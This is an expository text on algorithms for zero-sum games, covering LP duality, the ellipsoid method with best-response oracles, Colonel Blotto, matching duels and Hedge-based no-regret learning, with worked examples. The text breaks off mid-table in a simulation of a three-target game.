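The left-hand side is what she earns from item i if the opponent puts it in position k. With 20 pages, the programme has 440 variables, 400 of these inequalities, and the constraints that make x doubly stochastic. For three equally likely items and the uniformly random order, the left-hand side is 1/18, 3/18 or 5/18 for k = 1, 2 or 3. Setting every aᵢ to 0 and the dₖ to these three numbers satisfies all nine inequalities and gives an objective of 9/18 = 1/2. These multipliers are therefore a short proof that the random order wins at least half the time.

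The solution is exact because the linear programme is equivalent to the game. Some optimal pair (x, λ) is a vertex of the feasible region. By Cramer's rule, its coordinates are ratios of determinants. If the entries of M and the coefficients of the inequalities are rational, the numerators and denominators of these coordinates have polynomially many digits, so a polynomial-time algorithm can compute them exactly. The x part need not be a vertex of X, so a method that searches only the vertices of the feasible region can still return a randomised strategy.

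The dual of the whole programme is the corresponding programme for player 2, in which the multipliers on the n′ equations are the coordinates of his strategy y. Most linear programming software reports these multipliers along with the solution, so one run gives both players' strategies.

### The attacker's side of the three-target game

In the game with three targets worth 1, 2 and 3 and one guard, the attacker's expected gain is y₁ + 2y₂ + 3y₃ minus the damage that the guard prevents, x₁y₁ + 2x₂y₂ + 3x₃y₃. The defender picks coverage probabilities that sum to 1 so as to prevent as much damage as possible. The dual of her problem is to find the smallest r that is at least as large as each of y₁, 2y₂ and 3y₃. Writing vᵢ for the worth of target i, the attacker's programme is

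maximise Σ vᵢyᵢ − r subject to r ≥ vᵢyᵢ for each i, y ≥ 0 and Σ yᵢ = 1.

This programme is small enough to solve by hand. For a fixed r, the attacker should put as much probability as r allows on the most valuable targets, so y₃ = r/3 and y₂ = r/2, and the rest goes to target 1. Then y₁ = 1 − 5r/6 and the objective is 1 + r/6, which rises with r until y₁ reaches 0 at r = 1.2. Raising r further only moves probability from target 2 to target 3, and the objective becomes 2 − 2r/3, which falls. The maximum is therefore at r = 1.2, where y = (0, 0.6, 0.4) and the attacker gains 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2, as before.

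Multiplying r ≥ 2y₂ by 0.4 and r ≥ 3y₃ by 0.6 and adding them gives r ≥ 0.8y₂ + 1.8y₃. The attacker's objective is then at most y₁ + 1.2y₂ + 1.2y₃, which cannot exceed 1.2. The multipliers on the three constraints, 0, 0.4 and 0.6, are the defender's coverage probabilities.

Adding guards makes the matrix much larger but the linear programme only a little larger. For ten guards and 100 targets, the matrix has to list about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to cover the targets. In the programme, the coverage probabilities for k guards lie between 0 and 1 and sum to k, so the attacker subtracts kr + Σ sᵢ instead of r, where r + sᵢ ≥ vᵢyᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0. This takes 201 variables for 100 targets. In the three-target game, a second guard cuts the attacker's gain from 1.2 to 6/11, or about 0.55.

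### From games to linear programmes and back

Abraham Charnes showed in 1953 that a pair of dual linear programmes solves "constrained games", which are matrix games whose mixed strategies must satisfy extra linear inequalities. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel applied the same dualisation to the sequence form in 1994. If the opponent must bet or fold with one of 1,326 poker hands, player 1's programme has one multiplier for the empty sequence, one for each hand, and one inequality for each of the opponent's sequences. At the optimum, the multiplier for a hand is player 1's expected payoff when the opponent holds that hand and plays it as well as possible, weighted by the hand's probability.

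Games can also solve linear programmes. According to von Stengel, George Dantzig explained his first ideas about linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947. Von Neumann answered with a lecture on duality, which he conjectured to be equivalent to his minimax theorem. In 1951 Dantzig took the problem of minimising c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0, together with its dual, maximising b·y subject to Aᵀy ≤ c and y ≥ 0, and built a symmetric game from A, b and c. The value of a symmetric zero-sum game is 0. The minimax strategies of Dantzig's game are the nonnegative lists (y, x, t) that sum to 1 and satisfy

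Ax ≥ tb, Aᵀy ≤ tc and b·y ≥ c·x.

If t is positive, dividing x and y by t gives feasible solutions to both problems. For feasible solutions, b·y cannot exceed c·x, so b·y equals c·x and both solutions are optimal. If b·y is greater than c·x, at least one of the problems has no feasible solution.

Dantzig pointed out the remaining case, in which t = 0 and b·y = c·x. It can occur when the problem is to minimise 0·x subject to x ≥ 1, for which the conditions reduce to x ≥ t and y = 0. The strategy (y, x, t) = (0, ½, ½) gives the optimal solution x/t = 1, but (0, 1, 0) is also minimax and gives no information about the problem. A game solver could return either.

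Adler (2013), in *The equivalence of linear programs and zero-sum games*, closed this gap. The usual proof used Farkas' lemma to show that an informative strategy always exists. Adler calls this argument something of a tautology, because Farkas' lemma proves strong duality directly. The argument also does not help a solver that has returned an uninformative strategy. Adler first restates the linear programme as the problem of finding an x ≥ 0 with Ax = b or showing that there is none. The uninformative case then produces a nonzero x̃ ≥ 0 with Ax̃ = 0, a direction in which any feasible region would extend forever.

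Adler gives two fixes. The first adds an upper bound on the sum of the variables, large enough that a solvable problem stays solvable. For integer data with m equations and entries of size at most θ, the bound m(√m θ)ᵐ + 1 is enough, and only one game then has to be solved. In the tiny example, adding x ≤ 2 is enough, because it leaves no strategy with t = 0. The second fix also works for arbitrary real numbers, for which nobody knows how to compute such a bound efficiently. Adding a large enough multiple of x̃ to any solution gives a solution in which every variable that is positive in x̃ is positive too, so one can drop the sign conditions on these variables, eliminate them, and solve the game for the smaller problem that remains. Repeating this takes at most as many games as there are variables. Von Stengel later added a row to Dantzig's game so that every minimax strategy gives either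 an optimal solution or a proof that none exists.

A best response over a polytope with a short description is the solution of a linear programme, so a routine for matrix games can compute it using Adler's reduction. The reduction produces a new game whose matrix contains the polytope's inequalities, not a game played over the polytope. This matrix is exponentially large if the polytope has exponentially many facets and no shorter description.

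### How fast linear programming is

The best proven running times come from interior-point methods. These add a penalty, called a barrier, to the objective. The barrier grows without limit near the boundary of the feasible region. The methods then gradually shrink the penalty's weight and follow the optimum as it moves from the middle of the region towards the boundary. With the classic logarithmic barrier this takes about √n steps for n constraints, and each step solves a system of linear equations. Because the system changes only slightly between steps, newer algorithms reuse earlier work.

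A linear programme with n variables and on the order of n constraints takes about as long to solve as multiplying two n × n matrices, up to logarithmic factors (Song and Zhang, 2026, *A Matrix Lee–Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming*). *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) put matrix multiplication time at n^2.371339. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent is at most 9/4, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) reached the same bound with an explicit construction. The best bound for linear programming is therefore about n^2.25.

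Faster matrix multiplication alone would not have made linear programming equally fast. The running time in *A faster algorithm for solving general LPs* is the sum of three terms, n^ω, n^(2.5 − α/2) and n^(2+1/18). Here ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, and α is the largest exponent for which an n × n matrix can be multiplied by an n × n^α matrix in about n² operations. With the older estimate of α, about 0.31, the middle term is roughly n^2.34. This term was smaller than n^ω when the estimate of ω was 2.37, but it would now dominate. Song and Zhang cite a 2026 algorithm by Song, as well as the older ones, for the claim that linear programming keeps pace with multiplication.

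This running time cannot be improved much with the same approach. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* calculated how fast these algorithms would run if ω were 2, as most researchers expected. In November, OpenAI released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The proof does not rule out a faster algorithm for linear programming that avoids multiplying large matrices.

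When one player's polytope has many more inequalities than coordinates, the programme can be solved much faster than one would expect from its number of constraints. *Solving Tall Dense Linear Programs in Nearly Linear Time* (van den Brand, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that solves a programme with d variables and n constraints in about nd + d³ operations. If Y is the polytope with many inequalities, it is faster to solve player 2's programme, where those inequalities are constraints rather than variables, and read player 1's strategy from the multipliers.

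All these bounds also grow with the required precision or the number of digits in the input. Whether an algorithm could avoid this dependence was an open question from 1979, when Khachiyan gave the first polynomial-time method, until November 2026. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI has found a strongly polynomial algorithm, one whose number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints. Since the dualised programme only rearranges the game's data, every bilinear game with short descriptions now has a strongly polynomial algorithm too.

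### Solvers in practice

Game-solving software relies on older methods, mainly the simplex method and interior-point methods with ordinary matrix arithmetic. The simplex method walks from corner to corner along the edges of the feasible region, and OpenAI also proved in November that on some polytopes even the shortest such walk between two corners is superpolynomially long. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, expects little practical effect, because the smallest polytope in the construction has an astronomically large dimension and real simplex codes slightly perturb the problem's bounds. She and her colleagues had already proved that the simplex method runs in polynomial time with such perturbations.

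For large games, memory is often a tighter limit than running time. In 2005 Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm solved Rhode Island Hold'em, a simplified poker game whose sequence-form programme has about 91 million rows. They merged equivalent situations to reduce it to about 1.2 million rows, and a commercial interior-point solver then took about a week.

Memory use depends mostly on the number of nonzero entries in the constraints, which extra variables can reduce. In the ranking duel, each inequality contains a sum of up to k entries of x, giving about 500 million nonzero entries for 1,000 pages. Giving each partial sum x(i, 1) + … + x(i, k) its own variable, equal to the previous partial sum plus x(i, k), cuts this to about 7 million. In 2020, Brian Zhang and Sandholm used a general version of this technique, factoring the payoff matrix into sparse pieces, and found that standard linear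 programming solvers could then compete with the iterative methods that most researchers use for large poker games.

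## Exact equilibria from a best-response oracle

The dualised programme has a multiplier for every inequality that describes Y, which makes it too large for a game over perfect matchings. In such a game, the programme before dualising has exponentially many constraints, because each pure strategy of the opponent contributes one, but it has only n + 1 variables, the n coordinates of x and the guaranteed payoff v. The ellipsoid method can solve a programme like this using only a separation oracle, which takes a point and either confirms that it satisfies every constraint or returns a constraint that it violates. Best responses are enough to build this oracle. Ahmadinejad and colleagues turned this idea into a general method and used it to give the first polynomial-time algorithm for Colonel Blotto.

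### The ellipsoid method

Khachiyan's polynomial-time algorithm of 1979 was the ellipsoid method. An ellipsoid is a ball stretched or squashed along its axes. To find out whether any strategy guarantees player 1 a payoff of at least v, the method goes through these steps:

1. Start with an ellipsoid large enough to contain every point that could satisfy the constraints.
2. Give its centre to the separation oracle, and stop if the centre satisfies them all.
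3. Otherwise, take the violated constraint that the oracle returns. All feasible points lie on one side of the plane that runs through the centre parallel to the constraint's boundary, so discard the other half of the ellipsoid.
4. Enclose the remaining half in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it, and return to step 2.

With two variables, each new ellipsoid has about 77% of the area of the last one. The volume shrinks more slowly with more variables. With the 1,011 variables of a Blotto game with 100 troops and 10 battlefields, it takes about 1,400 cuts to halve the volume. The method stops once the ellipsoid is too small to contain any nonempty region that data of the given length could describe, which proves that no strategy guarantees v. The number of cuts is polynomial in the number of variables and the number of digits in the data, and does not depend on the number of constraints.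 A feasible region may also be flat, for example because probabilities must sum to 1, and then it has no volume. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus* (2025), which sketches the method, notes that later work extended it to this case.

A binary search over v then narrows the range that contains the value of the game. The value is a fraction whose denominator has a bounded number of digits, so once the range is narrow enough, it contains only one such fraction, which is the exact value.

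The three-target game needs cuts for only two of its targets. Suppose the defender wants to lose at most 1.2 and starts with the coverage (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The attacker's best response is target 3, where her loss is 2. The violated constraint is 3(1 − x₃) ≤ 1.2, or x₃ ≥ 0.6. Suppose she next tries (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), which satisfies this constraint. The best response is now target 2, where her loss is 1.8, and the violated constraint is 2(1 − x₂) ≤ 1.2, or x₂ ≥ 0.4. The only coverage that satisfies both constraints is the minimax strategy (0, 0.4, 0.6). For any loss below 1.2, the constraints for the same two targets would require x₂ + x₃ to exceed 1, so 1.2 is the smallest loss she can guarantee.

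### Optimisation, separation and membership

Computing a best response means maximising a linear function over a polytope, while the ellipsoid method requires separation. In 1981 Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for either task gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the other.

The ellipsoid method takes care of one direction, since it optimises using a separation oracle. For the other direction, suppose that we can optimise over X and want to know whether a point x lies in it. If it does not, there are numbers a₀ and a = (a₁, …, aₙ) with

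a₀ + a·x < 0 and a₀ + a·u ≥ 0 for every vertex u of X.

These numbers describe an inequality that holds everywhere in X and fails at x. Finding them is a problem with few unknowns and a huge number of constraints, one for each vertex of X. To check a candidate pair (a₀, a), we minimise a·u over X. If the minimum is below −a₀, the minimising vertex gives a violated constraint. So we can run the ellipsoid method over pairs (a₀, a), using the optimisation routine as its separation oracle. The search either finds a separating inequality or proves that there is none, in which case x lies in X.

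The theorem also covers convex sets with curved boundaries, whose optimal points may have irrational coordinates. *Sums of squares in polynomial time* (2026) explains that, for these sets, the equivalence holds for weak versions of the tasks, which allow a small error. For polytopes with rational vertices, the answers can be exact.

A membership oracle reports whether a point lies in the polytope, but gives no separating inequality when it does not. It is enough for optimisation if we also know a point z in the interior of the polytope. We can then use binary search to find where the segment from z to an outside point crosses the boundary. Doing the same for nearby outside points shows how the boundary tilts, which gives a separating inequality.

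Xu states this result for any known point of the polytope, but the point must lie in the interior. Suppose that X is the line segment from the origin, which we know, to an unknown nonzero corner w of the cube [0,1]ⁿ. A membership oracle answers "no" at every point off the segment, and the segment could run in any of 2ⁿ − 1 directions, so finding w can take exponentially many tests. An optimisation routine finds w in one call, by maximising the sum of the coordinates. The need for an interior point matters again in the reverse reduction, from equilibria to best responses.

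### From best responses to an equilibrium

The programme for player 1 has two kinds of constraints, and Ahmadinejad and colleagues check each with a best-response oracle. To check the payoff constraints at a point (x, v), they compute player 2's best response y to x, which takes one oracle call. If xᵀMy is less than v, then y gives a violated constraint. Otherwise, all the payoff constraints hold. To check that x belongs to X, they use player 1's best responses to search for a separating inequality, as above. Each membership check therefore requires a complete run of the ellipsoid method inside another one.

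The result is a point x of X, which player 1 still has to turn into a lottery over pure strategies. Let p(u) be the unknown probability of pure strategy u. The conditions Σ p(u) = 1 and Σ p(u)·u = x are n + 1 equations in exponentially many unknowns. The dual programme has n + 1 unknowns and one constraint for each pure strategy, so the ellipsoid method can solve it with the best-response oracle, without a game-specific rounding procedure.

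During the computation, the oracle returns only polynomially many pure strategies. The dual has the same optimal value with only the constraints for these strategies, so some lottery over them has average x, and we can find it with an ordinary linear programme. That programme has n + 1 equations, and a vertex solution has at most that many positive probabilities, so player 1 never needs to mix more than n + 1 pure strategies.

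Ahmadinejad and colleagues call a zero-sum game polynomially separable if it has a bilinear form with polynomially many coordinates and a polynomial-time algorithm can decide, for any number a₀ and vector a, whether some pure strategy u satisfies a₀ + a·u ≥ 0. They prove that an equilibrium of any such game can be found in polynomial time. Every game whose polytopes have short descriptions is polynomially separable, because a linear programme can decide whether such a u exists.

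Some games with short descriptions are also simpler to handle this way. In the ranking duel, a best response is a maximum-weight matching between pages and positions. In the binary search duel, a recurrence finds the best subtree for each interval of consecutive items at each depth. It picks as the root the item c that maximizes the score of c at that depth plus the scores of the best subtrees one level down for the items on either side of c.

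### Colonel Blotto

The method applies to Blotto in a general form. The two armies may differ in size, and each battlefield i may have any payoff table uᵢ(s, t) for s troops against t. In terms of the marginals, x(i, s) for player 1 and y(i, t) for player 2, the payoff is

Σᵢ Σₛ Σₜ x(i, s) · y(i, t) · uᵢ(s, t),

which is bilinear. Against a known opponent, placing s troops on battlefield i therefore scores Σₜ y(i, t) · uᵢ(s, t).

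Dynamic programming finds the allocation with the highest total score by adding one battlefield at a time. Let d(i, t) be the best total score from the first i battlefields using exactly t troops. Then

d(i, t) = max over s from 0 to t of d(i − 1, t − s) + (score for s troops on battlefield i).

Suppose that both commanders have three troops and there are three battlefields, each worth 1, with a tie worth ½ to each side. The opponent plays (2, 1, 0) or (1, 1, 1) with equal probability. The scores are:

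| | 0 troops | 1 troop | 2 troops | 3 troops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Battlefield 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Battlefield 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

For the first battlefield alone, the best totals are the entries of its row. For the first two together, the best totals with 0, 1, 2 and 3 troops are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.25. Putting 0, 1, 2 or 3 troops on the third battlefield then gives totals of 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and 0 + 1 = 1. The best total is 1.75, with one troop on battlefield 3 and the other two on battlefield 2, so the best response is (0, 2, 1). With 100 troops and 10 battlefields, the same procedure compares about 51,500 options instead of trillions of allocations.

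It follows that Blotto is solvable in time polynomial in the number of troops, rather than in the number of digits in that number, because the payoff tables have a row or column for each possible number of troops. The decomposition needs few allocations. With 100 troops and 10 battlefields, the 1,010 marginals satisfy 11 equations, since the probabilities on each battlefield sum to 1 and the expected total is 100. The polytope therefore has dimension at most 999, and some minimax strategy mixes at most 1,000 allocations.

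Blotto with arbitrary payoff tables is at least as general as matrix games. Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016), in *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game*, point out that a commander with r − 1 troops and two battlefields has r pure strategies, so the payoff table of one battlefield can hold any matrix game. If battlefield payoffs need not sum to zero, the same construction contains every two-player game, and computing an equilibrium is then PPAD-complete, which makes a polynomial-time algorithm unlikely.

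Ahmadinejad and colleagues also solve General Lotto, a relative of Blotto with infinitely many pure strategies. Each player chooses a probability distribution over the nonnegative integers with a prescribed mean, a number is drawn from each distribution, and the payoff depends on the difference. The main step is to bound the numbers that an equilibrium strategy can use. When the higher number wins and the larger of the two means is b, the bound is 32b + 5. Each strategy is then a finite probability vector with a fixed mean. Two equations and the nonnegativity constraints describe the set of these vectors, so the single linear programme for polytopes with short descriptions can also solve this game.

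### The matching duel

In the matching duel, both players choose a perfect matching in the same weighted network. The winner is the player who matched a randomly drawn node by the heavier link. Ahmadinejad and colleagues give the example of websites that compete to pair people up. The ranking duel is a special case in which the network has pages on one side and positions on the other.

A matching with the highest total weight can lose this duel. For example, a ring of six nodes with links of weight 100, 5, 1, 5, 1 and 5, in order, has two perfect matchings. One uses the links of weight 100, 1 and 1, for a total of 102, and the other uses the three links of weight 5, for a total of 15. The two nodes at the ends of the heaviest link do better in the first matching, and the other four do better in the second. If every node is equally likely to be drawn, the lighter matching wins with probability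 2/3.

For general networks, Rothvoss's bound rules out the single linear programme, but best responses are still easy to compute. The coordinates are the probabilities that the player uses each link. Against a known opponent, each end of a link is worth the probability that the opponent matches that node by a lighter link minus the probability that he matches it by a heavier one, all multiplied by the probability that chance draws the node. A link's score is the sum over its two ends. A best response is a perfect matching with the highest total score, which Edmonds's algorithm finds. The matching duel is therefore polynomially separable, and both players have minimax strategies that mix at most m + 1 matchings, where m is the number of links.

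### Approximate oracles

For some games, nobody knows how to solve the separation problem exactly. Ahmadinejad and colleagues extend their method to work with an ε-separation oracle. Given a linear condition, this oracle finds a pure strategy that satisfies the condition whenever some strategy satisfies it by a distance of at least ε, but it may miss strategies that satisfy it only narrowly. They prove that this oracle is enough to approximate the equilibrium payoffs.

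It gives the approximate value of the game but not a strategy. With an imprecise oracle, the membership test can accept a point slightly outside X. The theorem guarantees that some strategy in X lies within ε of this point and is nearly minimax, but does not identify that strategy. The point itself may not decompose into an average of pure strategies.

The oracle also has to be very precise. To reach an error of ε in the payoffs, its error has to be ε/β, where β is the larger of 1 and the sum of the absolute values of M's entries. In the ranking duel with 20 pages, scored as wins minus losses, β is 380.

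The trouble comes from testing membership in X, and it disappears when player 1 has few pure strategies. X is then the set of all probability vectors, and a program can test membership exactly by checking that the coordinates are nonnegative and sum to 1. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2017) studies games of this kind. In its introductory example, a hider puts an object in one of n boxes and a searcher opens boxes in some order until she finds it. Opening box i costs cᵢ, and the searcher wants to minimize the total cost while the hider wants to maximize it. The hider has n pure strategies and the searcher has n!.

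If the hider chooses box i with probability xᵢ, the searcher's best response is to open the boxes in decreasing order of xᵢ/cᵢ, a rule that David Blackwell found. The hider's minimax strategy is to choose each box with probability proportional to its cost, which makes these ratios equal and gives every order the same expected cost. With boxes that cost 1 and 2 to open, the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. Opening the cheaper box first costs 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3 = 7/3 on average, and opening the more expensive box first costs 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 3 = 7/3.

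Hellerstein and colleagues assume an oracle that returns a search order whose cost is at most α times the lowest possible cost. The ellipsoid method uses this oracle to test whether a hider's strategy guarantees v. If the returned order costs less than v, the strategy fails the test, and the resulting cut never discards a strategy that does guarantee v. If the order costs at least v, every order costs at least v/α. The hider therefore gets a strategy that guarantees at least 1/α of the game's value.

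To get the searcher's strategy, they solve the smaller game in which the searcher may use only the orders that the oracle returned during the run. With the resulting mixture, the searcher's expected loss is at most α times the value. In the three-target game, the oracle returned attacks on targets 2 and 3. Solving the game with the attacker restricted to these two attacks gives the attacker's minimax strategy, (0, 0.6, 0.4).

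A game can have a known solution even if nobody knows how to compute best responses in it efficiently. Lidbetter solved the version of the box game with several hidden objects in 2013. The searcher's best response in that version is the order with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities of the possible hiding places. Hellerstein and colleagues describe the complexity of finding this order as open even for two objects, and their method does not apply here.

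### What the method costs, and what replaced it

Hellerstein and colleagues include their ellipsoid algorithm "for theoretical interest only" and run experiments with a learning method instead. For Blotto with N troops and K battlefields, Behnezhad and colleagues give the ellipsoid approach a running time of N¹²K⁴, while *Sampling Equilibria* (Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) gives N¹³K¹⁴. For 100 troops and 10 battlefields, these formulas give 10²⁸ and 10⁴⁰ steps. At 10¹⁸ steps per second, even the lower estimate would take about 300 years. Much of the running time comes from nesting, since every membership check runs its own ellipsoid method and every step of that method solves a dynamic programme.

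Behnezhad and colleagues removed the need for the ellipsoid method by expressing the dynamic programme as a small set of linear constraints. They draw a graph with a node for each pair (i, t), meaning that the first i battlefields have received t troops in total. An arrow from (i − 1, t) to (i, t + s) stands for placing s troops on battlefield i. Each allocation is a path, and a mixed strategy is one unit of flow whose marginals are sums of flow along arrows. The opponent's best response is the highest-scoring path in the opponent's own graph. The linear programme bounds that score with one variable D(i, t) for each node and one inequality for each arrow, which requires D(i, t + s) to be at least D(i − 1, t) plus the arrow's score.

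The whole programme has on the order of N²K variables and constraints. With an ordinary simplex solver on a dual-core machine, Behnezhad and colleagues solved a game with 20 troops per side and 10 battlefields in under four seconds. A game with 30 troops per side and 20 battlefields took just over nine minutes.

They also use Yannakakis's rectangles to prove that no description of the flows is smaller by more than a constant factor. An allocation can put more than half of the army on at most one battlefield, so no rectangle can cover two arrows that each carry more than half, and there are about N²K/8 such arrows. They state the bound for the polytope of marginals, but the proof concerns the flow variables. Different flows can have the same marginals, so the proof does not rule out a smaller description of the marginals alone.

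Beaglehole and colleagues find approximate equilibria faster than the exact methods find exact ones, by having the players repeat the game many times. In each round a player draws an allocation at random, favouring those that would have done well in earlier rounds. Drawing from trillions of allocations is feasible because the recurrence for best responses can be adapted, with a sum over s in place of the maximum and products in place of sums. For a fixed accuracy and fixed battlefield values, the time needed grows as K⁴ log⁴ N, up to smaller factors. It therefore grows only slowly with the size of the armies, whereas the exact methods need a variable for every possible number of troops on each battlefield.

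These algorithms assume indivisible troops, and running them on a fine grid does not always solve the version with divisible troops. Bichler and Ghosh give a game with two battlefields where, for arbitrarily fine grids, the game restricted to the grid has an exact equilibrium from which one player can gain 1/12 of the total value by choosing an allocation off the grid. A strategy on a grid places some exact number of troops on a battlefield with positive probability, so an opponent who places slightly more there wins instead of tying.

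Their own algorithm combines a learning method with dynamic programming to find an ε-equilibrium of the divisible game in time polynomial in 1/ε and the input length. If the larger budget and the total value of the battlefields are both 1, and no battlefield is worth more than half the smaller budget, a separate algorithm finds an exact equilibrium in time proportional to the number of battlefields, assuming exact real arithmetic.

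The matching duel has no compact programme to use in place of the ellipsoid method. Newer relatives of that method need fewer steps in theory, but *Quantum algorithms for optimizers* (2024) reports no practical solver based on one of the fastest, which dates from 2015. Xu suggests column generation as a practical alternative. It solves the game with a few pure strategies, uses the best-response oracle to find a useful strategy that is missing, adds it and repeats.

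## No-regret play against a best responder

A small error in the solution is often acceptable, and then a much simpler procedure can replace the ellipsoid method. A program simulates many rounds of the game, in which one player adjusts his strategy a little after each round and the other always plays a best response. The program then averages each player's strategies over all rounds. Freund and Schapire (1996) proved in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* that both averages get arbitrarily close to minimax strategies if play continues long enough. They also used this simulated game to explain boosting, a machine learning method that combines many weak prediction rules into one accurate rule.

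### Regret

In round t, player 1 chooses a point xₜ of X, player 2 chooses a point yₜ of Y, and player 1 receives xₜᵀMyₜ. After T rounds, each player can work out how much more a single fixed strategy would have earned against the moves that the opponent actually made. For the best such strategy, this amount is the player's regret:

R₁ = max over x of Σ xᵀMyₜ − Σ xₜᵀMyₜ,

R₂ = Σ xₜᵀMyₜ − min over y of Σ xₜᵀMy.

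Player 2's regret has the opposite signs because he wants the payoff to be low. Since payoffs are linear, the best fixed strategy is a best response to the opponent's average strategy.

A no-regret rule chooses strategies so that regret per round tends to 0 whatever the opponent does. In Freund and Schapire's setting, the learner can follow such a rule without knowing the payoff matrix. After each round, he observes only what each of his pure strategies would have earned.

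### From regret to equilibrium

Write x̄ and ȳ for the average strategies and A for the average payoff per round. Dividing the two definitions by T and rearranging gives

max over x of xᵀMȳ = A + R₁/T and min over y of x̄ᵀMy = A − R₂/T.

The first quantity is the most that player 1 can earn against ȳ, which is at least the value v. The second is the payoff that x̄ guarantees, which is at most v. They differ by (R₁ + R₂)/T, so neither average strategy can fall short of the value by more than that. If both regrets are at most r, both averages are 2r/T-minimax. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2019) call this a folk theorem in *Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions*.

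The difference between the two quantities is the duality gap of the pair. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) explains why one should measure progress by this gap rather than by the pair's payoff. A poor strategy can produce exactly the value of the game, as always covering target 2 does against the attacker's minimax strategy in the three-target game. Computing the gap takes two best-response calls, so a program can check it periodically and stop once it is small enough.

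Now suppose that only player 2 follows a no-regret rule. Player 1 sees yₜ before she moves and picks a reply whose payoff is within δ of the best. A simulation can allow this, because nobody is really playing. In every round, no strategy would have earned her more than δ above what she got, so no fixed strategy would have earned more than δT extra in total. Her regret is at most δT, and the equations above give both averages an error of at most

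δ + R₂/T.

The argument does not assume the minimax theorem. With exact replies, the gap shrinks to 0 as T grows, so the most player 1 can guarantee must equal the least player 2 can hold her to. Freund and Schapire point out that this is a very simple proof of von Neumann's theorem.

### Averages and single rounds

A player's regret is a sum over all rounds, so a bound on it guarantees nothing about any particular round. In the three-target game, for example, each of the best responder's pure replies would lose at least 2 to an attacker who knew of it, and only the mixture of all her replies is close to minimax.

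The learner is in a better position, because player 1 replies to each of his strategies. If the reply is exact, the payoff in round t is the most that player 1 can earn against yₜ. The lowest of these payoffs is at most their average A, which is at most v + R₂/T. The learner can therefore use the strategy from his best round instead of the average strategy, as Hellerstein and colleagues do for the hider in their search games. His last strategy has no such guarantee, and the proof does not rule out that his strategies circle the minimax strategy forever. In experiments by Farina and colleagues, however, the last strategies of some learning rules converged extremely fast in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards.

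### Multiplicative weights

The best-known no-regret rule is Hedge, which Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, adapted from an algorithm by Littlestone and Warmuth. They introduce it with a gambler who divides his stake among several friends according to how well each has been betting. For a player with n pure strategies whose gains lie between 0 and 1, the rule is as follows:

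1. Give every pure strategy a weight of 1.
2. In each round, play each pure strategy with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, multiply the weight of strategy i by e^(ηgᵢ), where gᵢ is what it would have gained and η > 0 is the learning rate.

The regret bound follows from watching the total weight. It starts at n and ends no lower than the weight of the best strategy, e^(ηG*), where G* is that strategy's total gain. In a round where the player uses probabilities p, the total grows by the factor Σ pᵢe^(ηgᵢ). Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, says that this factor is at most e^(ηp·g + η²/8), where p·g is the player's expected gain in that round. If G is the player's total gain, then e^(ηG*) ≤ n · e^(ηG + η²T/8). Taking logarithms gives

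regret = G* − G ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8.

A high learning rate makes the first term small and the second large. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln n / T), where the two terms are equal and the regret is at most √(T ln n / 2). Squaring the number of pure strategies therefore only doubles the number of rounds needed for a given error.

Freund and Schapire's original bound, √(2T ln n) + ln n, is about twice as large, so it requires about four times as many rounds. This choice of η also requires the player to fix T in advance. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018) gives a version with a learning rate of 2√(ln n / t) in round t, whose regret is at most √(T ln n) for every T. No rule can improve on the order of √(T ln n) against an arbitrary opponent, but faster methods exist when the program controls both players.

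Hedge is related to a much older method, fictitious play, in which each player best responds to the opponent's average strategy so far. The survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* describes Hedge as a soft version of fictitious play and credits Grigoriadis and Khachiyan with first solving zero-sum games efficiently this way in 1995.

### The three-target game, played 1,980 times

Let the attacker learn with Hedge while the defender best responds exactly. The attacker's gains lie between 0 and 3, so he divides them by 3 before updating his weights, and his regret in the original units is at most 3√(T ln 3 / 2). An error of 0.05 requires

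3√(ln 3 / (2T)) ≤ 0.05, or T ≥ 9 ln 3 / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,978.

With T = 1,980, the learning rate is about 0.0666, so a gain of 1, 2 or 3 raises a target's weight by 2.2%, 4.5% or 6.9%. Covering targets 1, 2 and 3 prevents expected damage of y₁, 2y₂ and 3y₃ respectively, and the defender covers the target with the largest value.

| Round | Attack probabilities | Defender covers | Gain from attacking 1, 2, 3 |
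|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | target 3 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 2 | 0.333, 0.341, 0.326 | target 3 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.333, 0.348, 0.319 | target 3 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 10 | 0.329, 0.402, 0.269 | target 3 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 11 | 0.328, 0.409, 0.263 | target 2 | 1, 0, 3 |
| 12 | 0.327, 0.399, 0.274 | target 3 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 13 | 0.326, 0.407, 0.267 | target 2 | 1, 0, 3 |

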